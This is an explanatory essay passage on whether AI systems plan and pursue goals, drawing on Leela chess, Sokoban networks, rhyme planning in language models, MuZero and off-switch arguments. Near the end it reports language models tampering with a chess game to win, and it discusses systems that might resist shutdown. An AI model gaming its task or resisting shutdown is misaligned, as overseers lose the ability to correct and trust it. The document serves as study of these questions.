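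Puzzles reward sacrifices, so almost anything that makes a network more aggressive should help it solve them. With steering, the network also solved about a third of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before, so steering does more than uncover hidden answers. But there is also evidence that steering weakens an override. When the researchers steered at layer 2 instead, the middle layers' answers to the recovered puzzles barely changed, and about three quarters of the improvement appeared in the final layer. Random pushes helped much less than safety-related ones. A preference for safe play therefore seems to be a main cause, although nobody has yet found how the network implements it.

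This preference is usually useful. The full network is about 600 rating points stronger than the policy read from layer 13, so the last layer helps far more than the missed sacrifices hurt. Forgotten puzzles are a good example of what Carlsmith calls messy goal-directedness, in which a habit that generally helps a system win can also make it miss a win.

### A higher score that does not decide the move

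In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, Leela's value output gives a higher chance of winning after the correct move than after the move the policy chose.

The network doesn't make this comparison when it chooses a move. To get the two scores, the researchers had to play each move on the board and run the network again. The value output gives an average chance of winning of only 21.6% at the puzzle position itself, and 75.6% after the correct move.

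The low first figure is roughly what one would expect if the policy were choosing the move. Sandmann and colleagues multiplied the policy's probability for each move by the chance of winning after it, and the products summed to 23.0%. The correct move contributes more than half of this total, because the policy gives it a 16.9% probability on average and usually wins after playing it. The value output thus forecasts the result for a player who will probably miss the win.

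A network can therefore represent a winning line, give the resulting position a high score when it arises, and still choose another move. A system with look-ahead and evaluation pursues what it evaluates highly only if the evaluation also helps decide its actions. In Leela's policy, the value output does not help choose the move. The CoinRun program similarly ran past the place where its value estimate was highest.

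The training signal doesn't explain the forgotten puzzles either. On each one, Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that Leela's developers use to produce training targets, and on average 93.1% of its visits went to the correct move. If these positions had come up in training, the policy would have learned from targets that strongly favoured the solution. They probably never came up, so the network applied a preference that had worked well in other positions.

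### What happens when the search is switched back on

Someone who thinks Leela pursues a win can reply that the policy is only one part of the engine, and that the search it guides may correct the policy's mistakes.

The queen puzzle shows how this could happen. The value output gives the position after either quiet queen move about −0.99 on the scale from −1 to +1. As the search tries the quiet moves, their averages stay close to −1, while the exploration bonus for the untried capture slowly grows. When the search finally tries the capture, the network scores the new position at almost +1. The search then visits the capture more often because of its high average, and the engine plays the move with the most visits.

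Sandmann and colleagues tested this by giving the engine different amounts of search. They also tried an engine whose policy came from one layer before the end, with the value output unchanged:

| Limit on positions searched | Forgotten puzzles solved, normal policy | Forgotten puzzles solved, earlier layer's policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 43.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% |
| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% |
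| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% |
| 800 | 97.8% | 98.6% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% |

The reply is largely right about the full engine. With the same network and value estimates, the engine goes from solving none of these puzzles to solving almost all of them, because search lets the estimates affect which move it plays. The policy still influences how soon this happens. When the search covers eight positions, the normal policy's bias against the solution lowers the engine's solve rate by about 22 percentage points, and a player short of time might not be able to search further.

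The result therefore differs between the full engine and the policy alone. The engine's evaluation governs its moves much more reliably than the policy's look-ahead governs the policy's moves. Sandmann and colleagues point out that when a network runs without an external search, nothing can correct an override of this kind.

Search can't correct every error in the network, because it depends on the value output being right about the positions it reaches. In 49 of the forgotten puzzles, even the search that produces training targets missed the solution, which Stockfish confirmed was winning. In most of these, the value output rated the position after the winning move as lost, so the search gave the move few visits.

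## Planning that arises in networks not built to plan

Leela's policy uses information about specific future moves, but a network can represent what comes later without having planned it. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) give the example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of its future outputs, yet the model plans nothing. A planner has to form a course of action, judge it by its predicted results, revise it if those results look bad, and act on it.

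The best evidence that a network can learn to do this, without anyone programming it in, comes from a puzzle game called Sokoban.

### A game that punishes short-sighted moves

In Sokoban, the player walks around a walled grid and pushes boxes onto targets. Researchers mostly use levels with four boxes and four targets on an 8 by 8 grid. The player can push a box but not pull it, so some mistakes are permanent. For example, a box pushed into a corner can't be moved out, so the level is lost if that corner isn't a target.

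Programs that learn the game typically earn 10 points for finishing a level and 1 point for each box they push onto a target, and lose 1 point for each box they push off a target. A program that looked only for the next point might push the nearest box onto the nearest target and block the only way to the other three.

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained a network on 900,000 levels using reward alone, with no model of the game and no search procedure. The network takes the level as input and outputs a probability for each move. It also outputs a value estimate, which is used in training but not to choose moves.

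Each of the network's three layers stores 32 numbers in memory for every square of the board and updates them using the numbers for neighbouring squares. The network runs through all three layers three times before each move, and each run is called a tick. It keeps its memory from one move to the next.

After a billion training steps, the network solved 99% of levels it had not been trained on. Networks modelled on planning algorithms did worse. One that used a model to simulate possible futures solved 84%, and one structured like a search tree solved 57%. The shape of the memory also mattered, since a similar network with a flat memory solved only 74%. Guez and colleagues built in no planner, but they did give the network a structure that suits the game.

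"An Investigation of Model-Free Planning" identifies planning by three effects: coping with new situations, learning from little data, and making good use of extra thinking time. To test the last one, the researchers made a network trained on the puzzle game Sokoban stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level. This improved its results by about 5% on medium-difficulty levels, which an earlier network had failed to solve in ten attempts. The network had trained on levels with four boxes, but lost only 3.5% of its performance on levels with seven.

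Guez and colleagues ask whether a definition of planning should exclude a network that imitates a planner almost perfectly. The answer may not matter for predicting what the network will do in familiar situations. But a large collection of rules of thumb might also produce behavior like a planner's.

### Reading the plan

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied the internal workings of a network of the same design. To count the network as planning, they required it to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and be influenced by them when it acts.

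They guessed that the network would store its plan square by square, using two concepts:

- *Agent approach direction*: the direction from which the player will next step onto this square, or "never".
- *Box push direction*: the direction in which the player will next push a box off this square, or "never".

Suppose the player will push a box right from square A to square B, then down to a target at C. The box push direction is "right" for A, "down" for B and "never" for C. The board alone does not determine these labels, because they depend on what the player will do.

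Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict each label from the 32 numbers that one layer stores for one square. These probes did far better than probes given the board itself, so the network had already computed much of the answer. Giving a probe the numbers for the surrounding squares as well hardly helped, which suggests that the network stores its plan for each square in that square's numbers.

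When the researchers drew the labels as arrows, the arrows usually joined up into routes from boxes to targets. Several routes grew at once over successive ticks, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Computer scientists call searching from both ends *bidirectional search*. It can be efficient because two short searches that meet in the middle often examine fewer possibilities than one long search.

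The network also revised its plans. In one level, it first planned the obvious route for a box, which was blocked, and then replaced it with a longer one. In another, it changed which target it planned to push a box to. Bush and colleagues take these examples as evidence that the network evaluates its plans, but the examples were selected, and a route could change for other reasons.

In a test of the effect of extra computation, the player had to stand still for five steps in each of 1,000 levels, which gave the network 15 extra ticks. Over those ticks, the plan decoded from the network matched the player's later behaviour more closely. The closer match shows that the plan was settling, but a bad plan can settle too. The extra time also helped the network solve more levels, so the plans were probably getting better.

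### Changing the plan

Bush and colleagues then edited the plan to test whether the player's behaviour would change to match. They built levels with a short route and a long one, where the player normally takes the short one. For each label, a probe has learned a pattern of 32 numbers. The researchers added the pattern for "never" to squares on the short route, and a direction pattern to a single square at the start of the long one. They tested this on 200 levels for the player's route and 200 for the route of a box. As a control, they used patterns from untrained probes. The table shows how often the player solved the level by the long route.

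| Layer edited | Player's route | Control | Box's route | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The control results varied widely across sets of random patterns, but the real patterns did better in every layer. The edit marked only the start of the long route, so the network had to compute the rest. In the examples that Bush and colleagues show, the decoded plan changed to follow the long route. These results are much stronger evidence of planning than a successful probe, because they show that the player acts on the stored plan and that the network completes a plan someone else has started.

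The plans also became easier to detect during training as the network became better at using extra time to think. Bush and colleagues saved a copy of the network after every million steps for the first 50 million. The better their probes could read a copy's plan, the more that copy gained from the extra time. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) reports that this gain emerged within 70 million steps. With further training, it grew on hard levels and shrank on medium ones, perhaps because the network no longer needed the extra time for those.

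### How the network extends a route

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the mechanism in another network of this design. Its three layers have 96 channels in all. Each channel is a grid with one number per square. They found that 59 of these channels hold the plan and called them *path channels*. A high number at a square in a "push right" channel, for example, means a box on that square will go right. Some channels hold the next ten or so moves and others hold later ones, so the network can plan to push two boxes through the same square in different directions.

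When the researchers erased what the path channels had carried over from earlier steps, the network solved 57.6% fewer levels. It solved 10.5% fewer when they did the same to the other 37 channels, and 41.3% fewer when they did it to 37 randomly chosen path channels.

The network builds a route in four stages:

1. It puts high values next to boxes and targets.
2. Small sets of weights, called *plan extension kernels*, copy a high value to the next square along the route. Some work forwards from boxes and others backwards from targets. The kernels that continue in a straight line are stronger than those that turn, so the network turns mainly when it can't go straight on.
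3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values. The same kernels carry these back along the route and erase it, which lets another route grow.
4. Where two directions compete at one square, each suppresses the other and the stronger one wins.

The third stage is a form of backtracking, which the researchers tested directly. In one level, a route growing back from a target ran into a wall, and the network abandoned that route and found another. When the researchers forced the values at the wall to be positive, the network planned a route through the wall.

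The researchers also used their knowledge of the mechanism to fix a failure. The network solved one level on a 20 by 20 grid but not on a 30 by 30 one, because the signal faded as the route got longer. Multiplying the relevant weights by 1.2 let it solve versions up to 40 by 40, although it had trained only on small boards. This would be hard to explain if the network had only memorised what to do in familiar positions.

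### Whether anything in the network scores the plan

Taufeeque and colleagues compare the values in the path channels to the action values that Q-learning stores. Targets produce positive values and obstacles produce negative ones, both kinds spread along the route, and the network picks the direction with the higher value. To that extent, the values serve as an evaluation function.

The path values do not measure reward, however. During training, the network lost 0.1 points for every step, so a longer route should have a lower value, but the path values don't appear to include this penalty. The network usually takes the shorter route because that route is completed first. If a route grows by one square from each end at every update, a route of 6 squares is complete after three updates and a route of 12 squares after six. The shorter route can then suppress the longer one without any part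 of the network needing to compare their lengths.

The researchers used this to make the network choose badly. They put two partial routes for a box into its memory, one of 13 squares and one of 7, each missing two squares. The network completed both and chose the longer one, which had reached the target with a higher value. When the long route was missing three squares and the short one two, the network chose the short one.

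The network also has a value output that predicts reward. Taufeeque and colleagues suspect that it does this by counting the active squares in the path channels. If so, the network estimates value from a plan it has already made, whereas Stockfish makes its estimates first and uses them to choose a plan.

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a mesa-optimizer, which Hubinger and colleagues define as having both an internal search and an explicit objective. The network generates routes, compares them and discards those that fail, which is good evidence of search. The evidence for an explicit objective is weaker. The path values favour routes that connect a box to a target, but the preference for short routes is spread across the weights that make routes grow, and the finished puzzle has no separate score that a researcher could reverse.

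Taufeeque and colleagues found the same main mechanisms in four more networks of the same design, each trained separately on the same game. They can't yet explain how the network decides when to switch from one box to another, or why a small and apparently irrelevant change to a level sometimes changes the plan. Bush and colleagues report some evidence of planning in a different type of network, and in a simplified version of Pac-Man.

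### Language models that choose a word in advance

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, but it can represent a later word in advance. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic examined how one of the company's models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, completed a rhyming couplet. The first line was "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model ended the second with "a starving rabbit". Patterns of activity for "rabbit" and "habit" were present at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

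When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" pattern, the model wrote a different line that led up to "habit". In a sample of 25 poems, they added a pattern for either "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the model ended the line with that word 70% of the time, often rewriting the whole line to make it fit. The researchers found patterns for a planned word in only about half of the poems they studied, so the model may not always plan, or their tools may have missed some plans.

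Hanna and Ameisen turn this into a definition with two conditions. In *forward planning*, a representation of a later word causes the model to produce that word. In *backward planning*, the same representation also causes the model to choose earlier words that prepare for it. They tested for both in Qwen-3, a family of open models, starting with sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". To continue with "an", the model must already represent "accountant". The largest model they analysed in detail, with 14 billion parameters, correctly chose "an" more than 80% of the time, while the two smallest always chose "a". Switching off the patterns that represent the coming noun made the models worse at choosing "an".

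The Qwen models planned much less in couplets. The largest rhymed about 60% of the time. When Hanna and Ameisen replaced the rhyme sound stored at the end of the first line, the model produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is forward planning. But the words it wrote before the rhyme did not make the new rhyme any easier to reach. The model seems to start the second line without a planned ending and retrieve the rhyme sound from the first line when the second is nearly finished.

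*What's the plan?* (2026) proposes another test of backward planning. The researcher takes a finished second line, removes the first line and the last word, and asks the model to complete the line. If the model wrote the line to lead up to "trick", it should produce "trick" more often than after other lines.

*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) shows that a probe can detect information that a model barely uses. In the largest model from each of three open families, a probe could read the coming rhyme from the activity at the line break. Ma and Rui then used activation patching to replace that activity with activity from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, this changed the rhyme to the new one up to 63% of the time. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, it had almost no effect, because those models keep referring back to the last word of the first line. Llama is the largest of the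 three, so size alone doesn't determine whether a model plans in this way.

*Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) repeated the poetry experiment on small open models and found that, across 8,640 lines of verse, nothing at the line break influenced the rhyme. The tested models choose the rhyme only when they reach it. The paper suggests that planning may begin above 2.6 billion parameters, but also that its tools may miss some forms of planning.

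Claude 3.5 Haiku thus chose an ending and wrote towards it, which goes well beyond representing a future word. It also represented two candidate endings. Nobody has shown that it evaluated a planned line and revised it before writing, as the Sokoban network does with its routes. The models in these studies are also smaller or older than the leading models at the end of 2026.

### Does agent-like behaviour imply agent-like structure?

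The *agent structure problem* is the question of whether a system that acts like an agent must contain a model of the world, a planner and a representation of what it values. Dennett held that predicting a system successfully from the intentional stance does not establish how it works, but some researchers suspect that behaviour does establish this if it is impressive enough.

John Wentworth's *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022) discusses a version of the conjecture that leaves out values. The conjecture is that a system that robustly steers distant parts of the world into a small range of possible states very probably has an internal world model and a search process, and that the probability approaches 1 for larger or more powerful systems. The researcher Thomas Kwa offered $5,000 for a proof.

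For Wentworth, a search process is any part of a system that takes in a goal, from a fairly wide range of possible goals, and returns a plan that achieves it. It must also be largely separate from the rest of the system, so that only goals, plans and questions to the world model pass between the two. This covers more than trying out actions one by one.

In a discussion of *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*, a commenter explains why one might expect the conjecture to be true. To control something far away, a system has to offset other influences on it, and offsetting them in advance requires predicting them. An ordinary thermostat needs no model, but one that could keep a room warm while a hostile civilisation tried to cool it would need a model and a way of finding responses to attacks it had never encountered.

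The obvious counterexample to the conjecture is a giant lookup table that lists an action for every possible series of observations. It could behave exactly like an agent while only looking up entries. One answer is that something had to fill in the table, and using an agent may be the only practical way to do that. The conjecture would then be about the system together with its history.

Another answer is to limit the length of the program. If a system makes one of two observations at each step, a table needs 2<sup>t</sup> rows to cover every series of t observations, or about 10<sup>30</sup> for 100 steps. A short program that does equally well must exploit some regularity. The hope is that it does so with a model and a planner, but it could be organised in some other way.

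Alex Flint raised an objection of this kind in the comments on Wentworth's post. Flint starts with an agent that first forms a model of the world and then searches for a plan, improving both by small steps. Someone could build another agent that starts with any plan and repeats three operations:

1. Sample several possible models of the world.
2. Score each one by how well it fits the evidence.
3. Adjust the plan slightly to suit each model, with larger adjustments for models that score better.

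In the long run, this agent should arrive at the same plan as the first one, but it never stores a best model or a set of probabilities over models. Someone with only its machine code might be unable to say which part was the model and which was the planner. Flint accepts that this agent would generally need more computation, and says it would be very interesting to prove that the most efficient agents must keep the model and planner separate.

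This objection seems right about the strict version of the conjecture, which requires separate parts. It is weaker against a looser version, because Flint's agent still uses models and improves a plan. Wentworth requires a disproof to show that nothing much like the conjecture is true.

Flint also gave examples of steering without planning, such as a virus that leaves a whole population coughing, or a script that takes over thousands of computers through an undiscovered security flaw. Another commenter, Adam Jermyn, replied that these are not robust. The script works only until someone fixes the flaw, whereas an agent would look for another.

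The Sokoban network is a real example of training for results alone producing much of the predicted structure. Four boxes and four targets can each be placed on 64 squares in 635,376 ways, which makes about 400 billion combinations, without counting different wall layouts. The network is not a lookup table, because it trained on only 900,000 levels and solves nearly all the levels it was not trained on.

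However, the network's parts are not separate in the way Wentworth requires. The plan extension kernels encode where a push sends a box and also extend the plan, so the same weights are part of both the model and the planner. The network also works for only a narrow range of goals. It can handle targets in new places and a few extra boxes, but no input makes it keep boxes off the targets. No one has found a value in the network that represents its tendency to choose short routes.

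The network therefore supports the looser version of the conjecture, and is some evidence against the idea that successful agents will divide cleanly into a model, a planner and values. It is also weak evidence about how common planning is, because researchers chose to study this design after it had already behaved like a planner, and its board-shaped memory makes it easy for a plan to spread from square to square. A theorem about general agents more firmly supports one part of the conjecture, that such agents have a world model, but doesn't establish whether they contain a planner or represent what they value.

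## Whether a goal can reach beyond the domain a system searches

A system that plans well can still choose only among the options it compares. Some critics of Omohundro's argument conclude that a chess program could never resist shutdown, however strong it became.

### The closed-domain objection

Broersen, of the research project Responsible Intelligent Systems, begins by doubting that programs have goals at all. On this view, the goal of winning belongs to the people who write the algorithm and define the space it searches. Using a neural network instead of hand-written rules only changes how the program arrives at good strategies. Broersen's main argument does not depend on this doubt about goals. Broersen grants that designers may find it useful to speak of a program's goals, as Dennett's intentional stance allows, but holds that the danger still doesn't follow.

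A chess engine's goal has meaning only within its search space. Its evaluation function takes a chess position and returns a number. "The computer is off" is not a chess position, so the function gives it no number, and the engine has no preference about it. More computing power would not change this. White has 20 legal moves in the starting position, and an engine a million times faster would look further ahead from each of them but still choose among the same 20.

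This is a strong objection to treating Stockfish as a small version of Omohundro's robot, because it holds however well the engine plays. But it applies only to the actions a program compares, and running a program can have other effects. Suppose a search fills the computer's memory and the operating system responds by closing other programs. The program then has more memory and plays better. If training also adjusted how widely the program searches, it could reinforce searches that use this much memory. The program would have learned to take resources from other programs without representing them. That would be a hazard, but a limit on memory would end it, because the program could not look for another way to get the same result.

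### Objectives that agree on the board

*Chess bots do not have goals* accepts that an engine optimises winning, or something close to it, among legal chess moves. The difficulty is that many utility functions agree about legal moves and disagree about everything else. For example:

| Objective | Legal moves | Someone reaches for the off switch during a game | The engine could edit the file that stores the position |
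|---|---|---|---|
| Win as many games as possible by any means | Play the best one | Stop them | Edit it |
| Win this game by legal moves | Play the best one | Stop them | Leave it alone |
| Win this game unless a person wants to stop | Play the best one | Let them | Leave it alone |
| Give the best chess move when asked | Play the best one | No preference | No preference |

With ten choices outside chess and two options for each, 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, sets of preferences would be consistent with perfect chess play. Training on chess games provides no way to select among them. The post adds that any part of the network devoted to the wider world would be wasted, since it could have been used for chess.

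The CoinRun program is a real case of two objectives that agreed during training and diverged afterwards. The count of 1,024 possible extensions shows only that playing chess well is no evidence for any of them. It does not show that a dangerous extension is unlikely, because nothing makes the possibilities equally probable. Thorstad makes the same objection to counting outcomes.

According to the post, an engine that was really trying to win would also protest at an opponent's illegal moves, lay traps for weaker players and look for more games. Chess engines do none of this, but they have no way to protest or to find opponents, so we can infer little about their preferences from the absence of this behavior. MuZero is an exception to the post's claim that an engine doesn't know that successive positions come from the same game. Schrittwieser and colleagues gave its network the last 100 positions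 of a chess game so that it could predict draws correctly.

### The reply from MIRI

A MIRI staff member who had worked on *The Problem* replied in the comments that they had never heard anyone at MIRI say that enough optimisation would make a chess bot dangerous. The chess example was meant to answer two common public objections: that AI will never beat people at cognitive tasks, and that it will never pursue a goal over a long period. On this view, chess systems are safe because they are narrow, not because they lack goals. They have so few possible outputs that a designer can list them all in advance and check whether any is dangerous.

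The list of possible moves in chess is short. A move goes from one square to another, so 64 × 63 = 4,032 pairs of squares cover everything except the choice of piece when a pawn promotes. A language model that writes 100 words from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 10<sup>470</sup> possible outputs, too many to check one by one.

The number of outputs is an imperfect guide to safety, however. A system that can answer only yes or no has two outputs, but a series of 1,000 answers can take 2<sup>1,000</sup> forms and could spell out a computer program. Chess moves are safe because each one only changes a position on a board.

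The poster also came to reject this criterion and proposed the narrowness of the training environment instead. The poster argued that a language model trained to play chess might become good at it without acquiring any desire to win, because the training would not reward one, and that all AI systems learn in somewhat narrow domains, since no training environment is as complex as the real world. The staff member doubted that training would need to match the world's complexity. For example, developers might train AI coders that help train AI scientists, which then help build a superintelligence.

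Broersen concedes that programs with a wider search space could find the tactics Omohundro describes. If someone taught chess to a military drone that could identify and kill combatants, nobody should be surprised if it killed its opponent. But Broersen thinks such examples beg the question, because they add the options that a chess program lacks. Broersen also doubts that a completely general search space makes sense, because it would have to be infinite in so many dimensions. However, the off-switch argument needs only a few actions beyond chess and a model of their effects.

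One way to tell which of these disagreements are about facts is to restate them without the word "goal":

| Question | Broersen | The poster | The MIRI staff member | Kind of disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would a chess engine resist shutdown? | No | No | No | None |
| Does the engine have a goal? | Only as a useful way of talking | Not simply the goal of winning | Yes | Mostly about the word |
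| Could a system with wider options use harmful means to win? | Yes | Chess training gives no reason to expect it | Yes, and nobody could check all its outputs | About facts, especially the effects of training |

The poster calls a system goal-oriented if its utility function has a simple description. "Trying to win" describes an engine's moves very well, but the description fails in the wider world, where the engine ignores many actions that would help it win. The staff member counts the steady pursuit of one result within the game as goal-oriented. They would make the same predictions about Stockfish, but could make different ones about a system that had learned in one setting and then received new options in another.

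### A model that nobody wrote

Broersen's argument assumes that people define the search space. This is largely true of AlphaZero, whose search uses the rules its programmers supplied to work out the position after each move, to exclude illegal moves and to recognise the end of a game. In MuZero, a neural network with three parts does almost all of this work:

1. A *representation function* turns recent observations, such as board positions, into a set of numbers called a hidden state.
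2. A *dynamics function* takes a hidden state and a possible action, and returns a predicted reward and the next hidden state.
3. A *prediction function* takes a hidden state and returns a policy and a value estimate.

MuZero searches a tree of hidden states much as AlphaZero searches a tree of positions. The real game supplies the legal moves for the current position but not for later ones, so MuZero's search can follow illegal moves or continue after checkmate. This does little harm, because the network learns in training to give a low probability to moves that never occur and to keep predicting the same value once a game has ended.

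To train the network, Schrittwieser and colleagues ran the model forward five steps along the actions of a recorded game and minimised

**l = Σ [ l<sup>r</sup>(u, r) + l<sup>v</sup>(z, v) + l<sup>p</sup>(π, p) ] + c‖θ‖²**

The sum runs over the steps, and its three terms measure the errors in the predicted reward r, value v and policy p against the actual reward u, the later result z and the search's visit shares π. The last term is the same as AlphaZero's. No term compares the hidden state with the board, so two positions with pieces on different squares could share a hidden state if the same predictions were correct for both. MuZero still matched AlphaZero at chess, shogi and Go without being given the rules.

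People still choose what MuZero observes, which actions it has and what earns a reward, but training determines what information the hidden state keeps. Suppose a similar system plays chess on a real board that it sees through a camera. Its operator sometimes reaches over and switches it off, and the game then counts as a loss. A hidden state that represented the approaching hand would predict results better, so training would tend to produce such a state, although nobody had decided to include the switch in the model. The system could choose only chess moves, so it could not block the hand, but it might still learn to play for a quicker win when it saw the hand coming.

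### What a model may leave out

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe exactly how much a model can leave out and still be good enough for planning. Planning repeatedly uses a calculation called a Bellman update, which estimates the value of a state from the states that may follow it:

**T<sub>π</sub>v(s) = E[ r(s, a) + γv(s′) ]**

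Here the policy π chooses the action a, the function v assigns each state a value, and E averages over the actions and next states. The reward r, the next state s′ and the weight γ on later rewards are as in Q-learning. Two models are *value equivalent* for a set of policies and a set of functions if they give the same update for every policy and function in those sets.

Suppose a throw of dice leads with equal probability to a winning position worth +1 or a losing position worth −1, with no immediate reward. If γ is 1, the update gives 0. A model that always predicts a drawn position worth 0 also gives 0, so it is value equivalent for this function even though it is wrong about every throw. But it is not value equivalent for a second function that gives 1 to both the winning and losing positions and 0 to the draw, because the correct update is then 1 and the model's is 0.

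Each new policy or function can rule out more models, until only the true one remains. Grimm and colleagues prove a limit on how many independent ways the surviving models can differ. In an environment with ten states and two actions, and policies that cover both actions, the limit is 180 for one function, 100 for five independent functions and 0 for ten. A system with a single purpose can therefore plan well with a model that has large gaps, while one with many purposes needs a fuller model. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model may support good decisions despite reproducing images badly, and accurate images don't guarantee that it captures everything that affects reward.

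The gaps in MuZero's model may be small in practice. Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, trained MuZero on five games together with a decoder, a network that reconstructs the board or screen from the hidden state. In Go and Gomoku, the reconstructed boards were accurate for the first few predicted steps and blurred by the twentieth. In three Atari games, the reconstructions were worse, especially for small moving objects. Because training rewarded accurate reconstruction, these results show that MuZero's hidden states can hold the board, but they are weaker evidence that the hidden states do so when MuZero is trained without a decoder.

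### Whether the learned model improves on the policy

A learned model could extend what a system pursues if it correctly predicted the results of actions that the system doesn't normally take. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) tested this in three fairly simple tasks by comparing the rewards that MuZero's model predicted for a sequence of actions with the rewards the sequence earned.

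MuZero's learned model made very accurate predictions over one or two steps, but they got worse over longer sequences, even for the actions MuZero usually chose. They were worst for the sequences MuZero was least likely to choose. In two of the tasks, models from early in training were also poor at evaluating the better policies MuZero learned later. If a model wrongly predicts that a good policy will do badly, searching deeper in that model won't find the policy.

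He and colleagues then measured how well MuZero could plan with its model. To isolate the model's contribution, they replaced the learned value estimates in the search with random play inside the model. They ran the search with the policy's guidance and without it, starting in the second case with equal weight on every action.

| Task | Search without the policy's guidance | Search with the policy's guidance |
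|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole: balance a pole on a moving cart | Worked to some extent, but much worse than with a perfect model | Somewhat better than the policy alone |
| Lunar Lander: land a spacecraft | Failed completely | Somewhat better than the policy alone |
| Breakout: break bricks with a ball | Failed completely | No better than the policy alone |

The policy thus does more than save time. It also keeps the search among familiar actions, where the model is most accurate.

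These results may not carry over to board games. Schrittwieser and colleagues found that in Go, MuZero's search played as well as a search that used the game's exact rules, even at ten seconds per move, about a hundred times longer than the searches used in training. In Atari games, longer searches soon stopped helping.

If a system has never tried to block an off switch, doing so is the kind of unfamiliar action that MuZero's model predicts badly. This gives Broersen's boundary some experimental support, but makes it gradual rather than fixed. A learned model becomes less accurate the further a situation is from what the system has experienced, and more varied experience would move the boundary outwards.

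### What an agent with many goals must know

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that an agent that does well at enough different goals must have learned an accurate model of its environment. The theorem makes these assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. Its probabilities don't change over time, and the agent can see which state it is in.
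- It is possible to get from any state to any other.
- The agent accepts any goal from a large set, and its choices involve no randomness. Each goal is a sequence of up to n subgoals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between several such sequences.
- For every goal in the set, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

Let P be the true probability that a particular action in a particular state leads to a particular next state. Someone who sees only the agent's choices can then calculate an estimate P̂ that satisfies

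**|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )**

For example, if P is 0.5, δ is 0.1 and n is 101, the estimate is within 0.075 of the truth. The error shrinks as the agent handles longer sequences or succeeds more often.

The proof works by offering the agent a series of bets. Suppose a robot's gripper picks up a chess piece on 70% of its attempts, and an experimenter wants to recover this figure from the robot's choices. She gives the robot a goal it can achieve either by pressing a green button and then succeeding at most k times in ten attempts, or by pressing a red button and then succeeding more than k times. With k at 6, a perfect agent presses red, because the chance of more than six successes is 65%. With k at 7, it presses green, because the chance of at most seven is 62%, and the experimenter can infer the 70% from this switch at 7 out of 10.

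Richens and colleagues prove that an agent whose goals concern only the next state can be optimal for all of them without its choices revealing anything about the environment's transition probabilities. A model becomes necessary only when goals involve several steps.

The theorem has no consequences for Stockfish, which plays for one result and already has the exact rules of chess. It matters for the general systems that the MIRI staff member had in mind. If a system is good at many long tasks in an environment that includes its own hardware, the theorem suggests that the system will contain a good deal of information about that hardware. This would satisfy the third premise of the off-switch argument, that the robot's model represents the effects of shutdown.

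The other premises need separate support. Richens and colleagues note that their theorem shows only that the agent's policy contains a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. The theorem also assumes that any state can lead to any other, so it doesn't apply to environments that include a permanent shutdown, though it may still apply if the shutdown is temporary.

The result depends less on its other assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends it to agents that choose partly at random and to environments they can see only in part. The extension also requires agents to succeed at fewer goals, although the estimates are less accurate for agents that use randomness.

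### Accurate in some places only

The requirement that an agent do well at every goal in the set is much harder to relax. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that if an agent is less than optimal and chooses only by its present state and goal, then for any allowed failure rate, it will exceed that rate on some sufficiently long goal. Small losses can accumulate. For example, an agent that achieves each subgoal 99% as often as the best possible agent has 37% of the best agent's chance of completing 100 in a row, and less than 1% of its chance of completing 500.

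Lu and colleagues therefore replace the general guarantee with a local one. They construct goals whose best chance of success depends on a single transition, the step from one state to another after a given action. If an agent does well on these goals, its choices must closely reflect the transition's true probability. With P at 0.5, δ at 0.01 and n at 100, their bound on the error is 0.008, compared with 0.071 from the earlier theorem.

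Much less follows from the agent's behaviour where it does badly. Lu and colleagues show that one can then construct a false model of the environment in which the same behaviour would count as successful. The agent may have a wrong model, or it may plan badly with a right one, and an observer cannot tell which from its choices alone.

They illustrated the difference in a maze with 625 squares. When they put a key and a door at transitions that had passed their test, the agent took nearly the best route to both. When they put a pen and paper at transitions that had failed it, the agent often got stuck going in circles. A practical drawback of the test is that the researcher must already know a transition's true probability or have a good estimate of it.

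A capable system might thus have an accurate model of the software it works on and a poor one of the machines it runs on. But tasks such as keeping a server running or restarting a failed program would require accurate knowledge of some of the events involved in shutting the system down.

### A chess player that can use the computer

The MIRI staff member guessed that anyone who expects a chess bot to become dangerous is probably counting systems like ChatGPT as chess bots, though their training covers far more than chess. A language model working as an agent may be able to send commands to the computer running the game, and its training data includes a great deal of text about what such commands do. Bondarenko and colleagues reported in 2025 that some language models, when told to win against a strong chess engine, tampered with the game instead of trying to win by legal moves. The experiment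 tested how models try to win when they have such options, so it is not direct evidence that a model would resist being switched off.

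## How to test whether a system has goals

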